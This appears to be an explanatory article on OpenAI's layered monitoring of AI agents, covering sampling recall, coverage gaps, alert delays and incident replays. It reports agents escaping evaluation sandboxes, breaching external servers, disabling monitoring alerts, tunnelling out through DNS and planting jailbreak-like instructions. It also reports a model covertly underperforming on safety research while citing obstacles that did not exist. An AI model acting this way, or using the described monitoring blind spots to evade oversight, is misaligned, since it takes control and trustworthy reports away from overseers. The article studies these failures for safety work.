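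The choice of monitoring model also matters. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on its sibling models, Terra and Luna, though partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. Diario TI points out that the post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't quantify the system's recall.

### Checking what the probes do not flag

OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If reviewers saw only flagged cases, they could measure the probes' precision but not their recall.

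For example, suppose the probes screen a million agent runs and flag 100,000, and the later layers confirm misconduct in 1,640 of those. A 5% sample of the other 900,000 runs contains 45,000, and the later layers confirm misconduct in 18. Each sampled run represents 20 unflagged ones, so

missed cases ≈ 18 / 0.05 = 360

recall ≈ 1,640 / (1,640 + 360) = 82%

The count of 18 cases depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 210 to 570, which puts recall between about 74% and 89%. That is precise enough for OpenAI to judge whether the probes are working reasonably well on common kinds of misconduct.

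The sample is much less informative about rare events. If the probes missed n cases, the chance that a 5% sample contains none of them is 0.95ⁿ, the same formula as in Gao's calculation. A sample of 45,000 runs with no misconduct is therefore compatible with 58 missed cases. If the probes missed one serious escape a month, it would take 20 months on average for one to appear in the sample.

Some real misconduct is rare enough for a monitor that checks only a sample to miss it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified 27 working summaries in which an unreleased OpenAI model had inserted instructions resembling jailbreaks. If these cases were independent, a 5% sample would have about a one in four chance of containing none of them.

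Smaller samples are much more likely to miss bad transcripts. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviewed some of its internal traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and that traffic included the incidents in which Claude models accessed real systems without permission during cybersecurity evaluations. A 0.2% sample needs 347 bad transcripts in the traffic to have an even chance of including one, compared with 14 for a 5% sample.

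A larger sample takes more computation. In the example, Layer 1 reads 145,000 runs, 45,000 of them from the sample. Sampling half of the unflagged traffic would raise the total to 550,000 and would still leave out a one-off event half the time.

The estimate also depends on how accurately the language model reviews the runs. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, the sample would contain about 45 false positives, more than the 18 real cases, so the later layers would have to check every flagged run. If the model never recognised some kind of misconduct, the estimate for that kind would be zero however large the sample was.

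Searching for very rare failures makes more sense than sampling for them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments to provoke misconduct, then adapt their next attempts to what they find. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. OpenAI can use such cases to test whether its monitors would catch them, but the cases don't show how often such misconduct occurs in ordinary traffic.

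### Which activity is watched

A monitor's recall applies only to activity that reaches the monitor. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, proposed that independent evaluators test these as separate claims: that monitors cover all internal uses of a model, and that they would detect an agent that went rogue. If c is the share of misconduct that occurs where a monitor is running, and r is the monitor's recall there, then

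share of misconduct caught = c × r

In the evaluations where the Hugging Face break-in began, c was zero. The agents came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so even a perfect monitor on ChatGPT would have missed everything they did. They escaped from the isolated environment of a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and coordinated through an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

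A certificate issued just before public release would also have come too late. Engineers could in principle certify a model before each evaluation, but certifying it during training is harder because every update changes the weights and could invalidate the proof. A monitor can keep running through these updates, although its threshold may need adjusting.

Monitoring is also difficult in hacking evaluations because attacking software is the assigned task. The monitor has to distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on anything else. The Layer 2 investigator can look up an evaluation's purpose, which should help.

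OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. But the treatment differs from place to place:

| Activity | First check | Alerts to OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of frontier models | Language model | At any hour |
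| Internal use of Codex | Language model | Switched off |
| Other internal work, including evaluations | Probes | Working hours only |
| Some public use of the most capable models | Adapted version of the system | Not routine |

METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found several gaps in an earlier version of the system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from stronger models was eligible for monitoring. At that coverage, a monitor with 90% recall would catch between 68% and 85% of misconduct if the misconduct were spread evenly across that traffic, which it may not be. Agents can also reduce the coverage themselves. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that some agents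 had weakened and turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks.

Each place also exposes different problems. During training, OpenAI tracks how the number of flags changes as the model learns, which helps it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Internal use can reveal other failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, once staff began using it, failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

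Even so, staff use a model differently from the public. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal traffic reflects its researchers' work, so findings from it may not apply elsewhere. Any estimate of the monitors' recall based on that traffic has the same limitation.

OpenAI also has less information about public use. The external version of the system monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. But it covers only one of the APIs that developers use to reach the models, and the monitor may have less context when OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data. These limits protect privacy but make it easier to miss a task that someone has spread over many requests.

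For these reasons, OpenAI doesn't treat monitoring as sufficient at any stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and that after release it relies more on the model's alignment and on limits to the model's access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

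### How quickly people can respond

The best evidence that the system can work in time is an incident from September 2026. A model in training used DNS queries, the lookups that translate website names into addresses, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

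OpenAI had found earlier incidents much more slowly. On 9 August, it discovered the jailbreak-like instructions that a model had put into its summaries on 18 July. In another case, a model looking for revenue data tried access keys that people had accidentally exposed online, and OpenAI found out ten days later. These cases aren't directly comparable with the September one, because an unexpected internet connection is easier to recognise than a strange sentence in a summary.

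OpenAI's monitoring usually runs alongside the agent instead of holding back each action until a check has finished. Training can then continue without waiting for every investigation, but any harm can also continue in the meantime. For frontier training and internal Codex use, Layer 1 checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Where alerts are on, the most urgent ones usually reach staff within another 15 minutes.

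An agent that misbehaved just after a check could therefore continue for about 45 minutes before anyone knew. That delay is short enough to stop an attack that takes a day to prepare. But an agent can publish a password with a single tool call, and an alert after that could only help limit the damage.

False alarms slow the response further. Diario TI reports that they prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts on around the clock for all its work. If the system checked 10 million runs a day and only one in a million produced a false alert after all the layers, there would still be ten false alerts a day. About three of them would come during an eight-hour night, which few people would tolerate for long.

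Because of the restriction to working hours, if an agent escaped from an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday, the alert would go unanswered for 63 hours. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then pause an experiment rather than wake someone, which is probably better.

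### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with the current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to intervene.

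The replay is good evidence that the current system can recognise this particular attack from records of the agents' actions. Rerunning the replay is also useful, because a later change to the monitors could make them miss the same attack.

Detecting this incident is weak evidence that the system would detect the next attack. A system that detected only 5% of serious incidents would still have a 5% chance of detecting this one, so a single success rules out very little. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to this incident, so detecting it shows less than detecting an unfamiliar one would. No independent group has published a check of the result.

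A replay also can't show how staff would respond to an alert or how the agents would react to staff. The 30 hours of warning would have helped only if someone had read the alert, believed it and stopped the right processes. If staff had shut down some agents, others might have changed their plans. Nor can the replay establish how often the monitors raise false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every run would have passed.

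Most importantly, a replay starts with the monitors switched on, but the original failure occurred because the monitors didn't cover the work. Only an inventory of OpenAI's activity could show whether another kind of work is still unmonitored.

The September case is stronger evidence because it was live, it was new to the monitors, and a person responded. But it is a single success, and OpenAI knows about it because the monitors caught it. There might be no record of comparable escapes that the monitors missed.

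### Work that is worse than it should be

The monitors did much worse at detecting covert underperformance, in which a model does less than it could without telling the user. OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes the model abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles during AI safety research. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour.

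OpenAI's staff noticed the problem before its monitors did. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes one researcher whose project stalled for days until they switched to another model. OpenAI measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks that were technically the same but had different names and comments, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other.

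A monitor that reads one session at a time is poorly suited to finding this, because an abandoned solution may be an honest mistake, and the evidence that it was deliberate comes from comparing sessions. Like the information leaks that Schneider's monitors can't detect, the problem depends on what the program would have done under different circumstances.

OpenAI's further analysis suggests how hard it would be to build a better monitor from the model's written reasoning:

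| Sessions included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to hold back | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

A monitor that searched for stated decisions to hold back would miss most of the problem. One that searched for ethical doubt would catch much more of it but raise many false alarms. In internal use, ethical doubts appeared in 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety research, while the model explicitly decided to hold back without telling the user in only 0.25% of tasks. Many of those doubts were probably harmless, and some led to an open refusal, which OpenAI would prefer. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation for the behaviour and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research.

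Reviewing a random 5% of unflagged sessions would not have solved this, because the reviewers would have read the same unremarkable transcripts. An activation probe might detect a decision that the model never writes down, but engineers would need labelled examples to train it. The paired tasks show that Astra did worse on average when the work looked like safety research, but they don't identify the sessions in which it could have done better.
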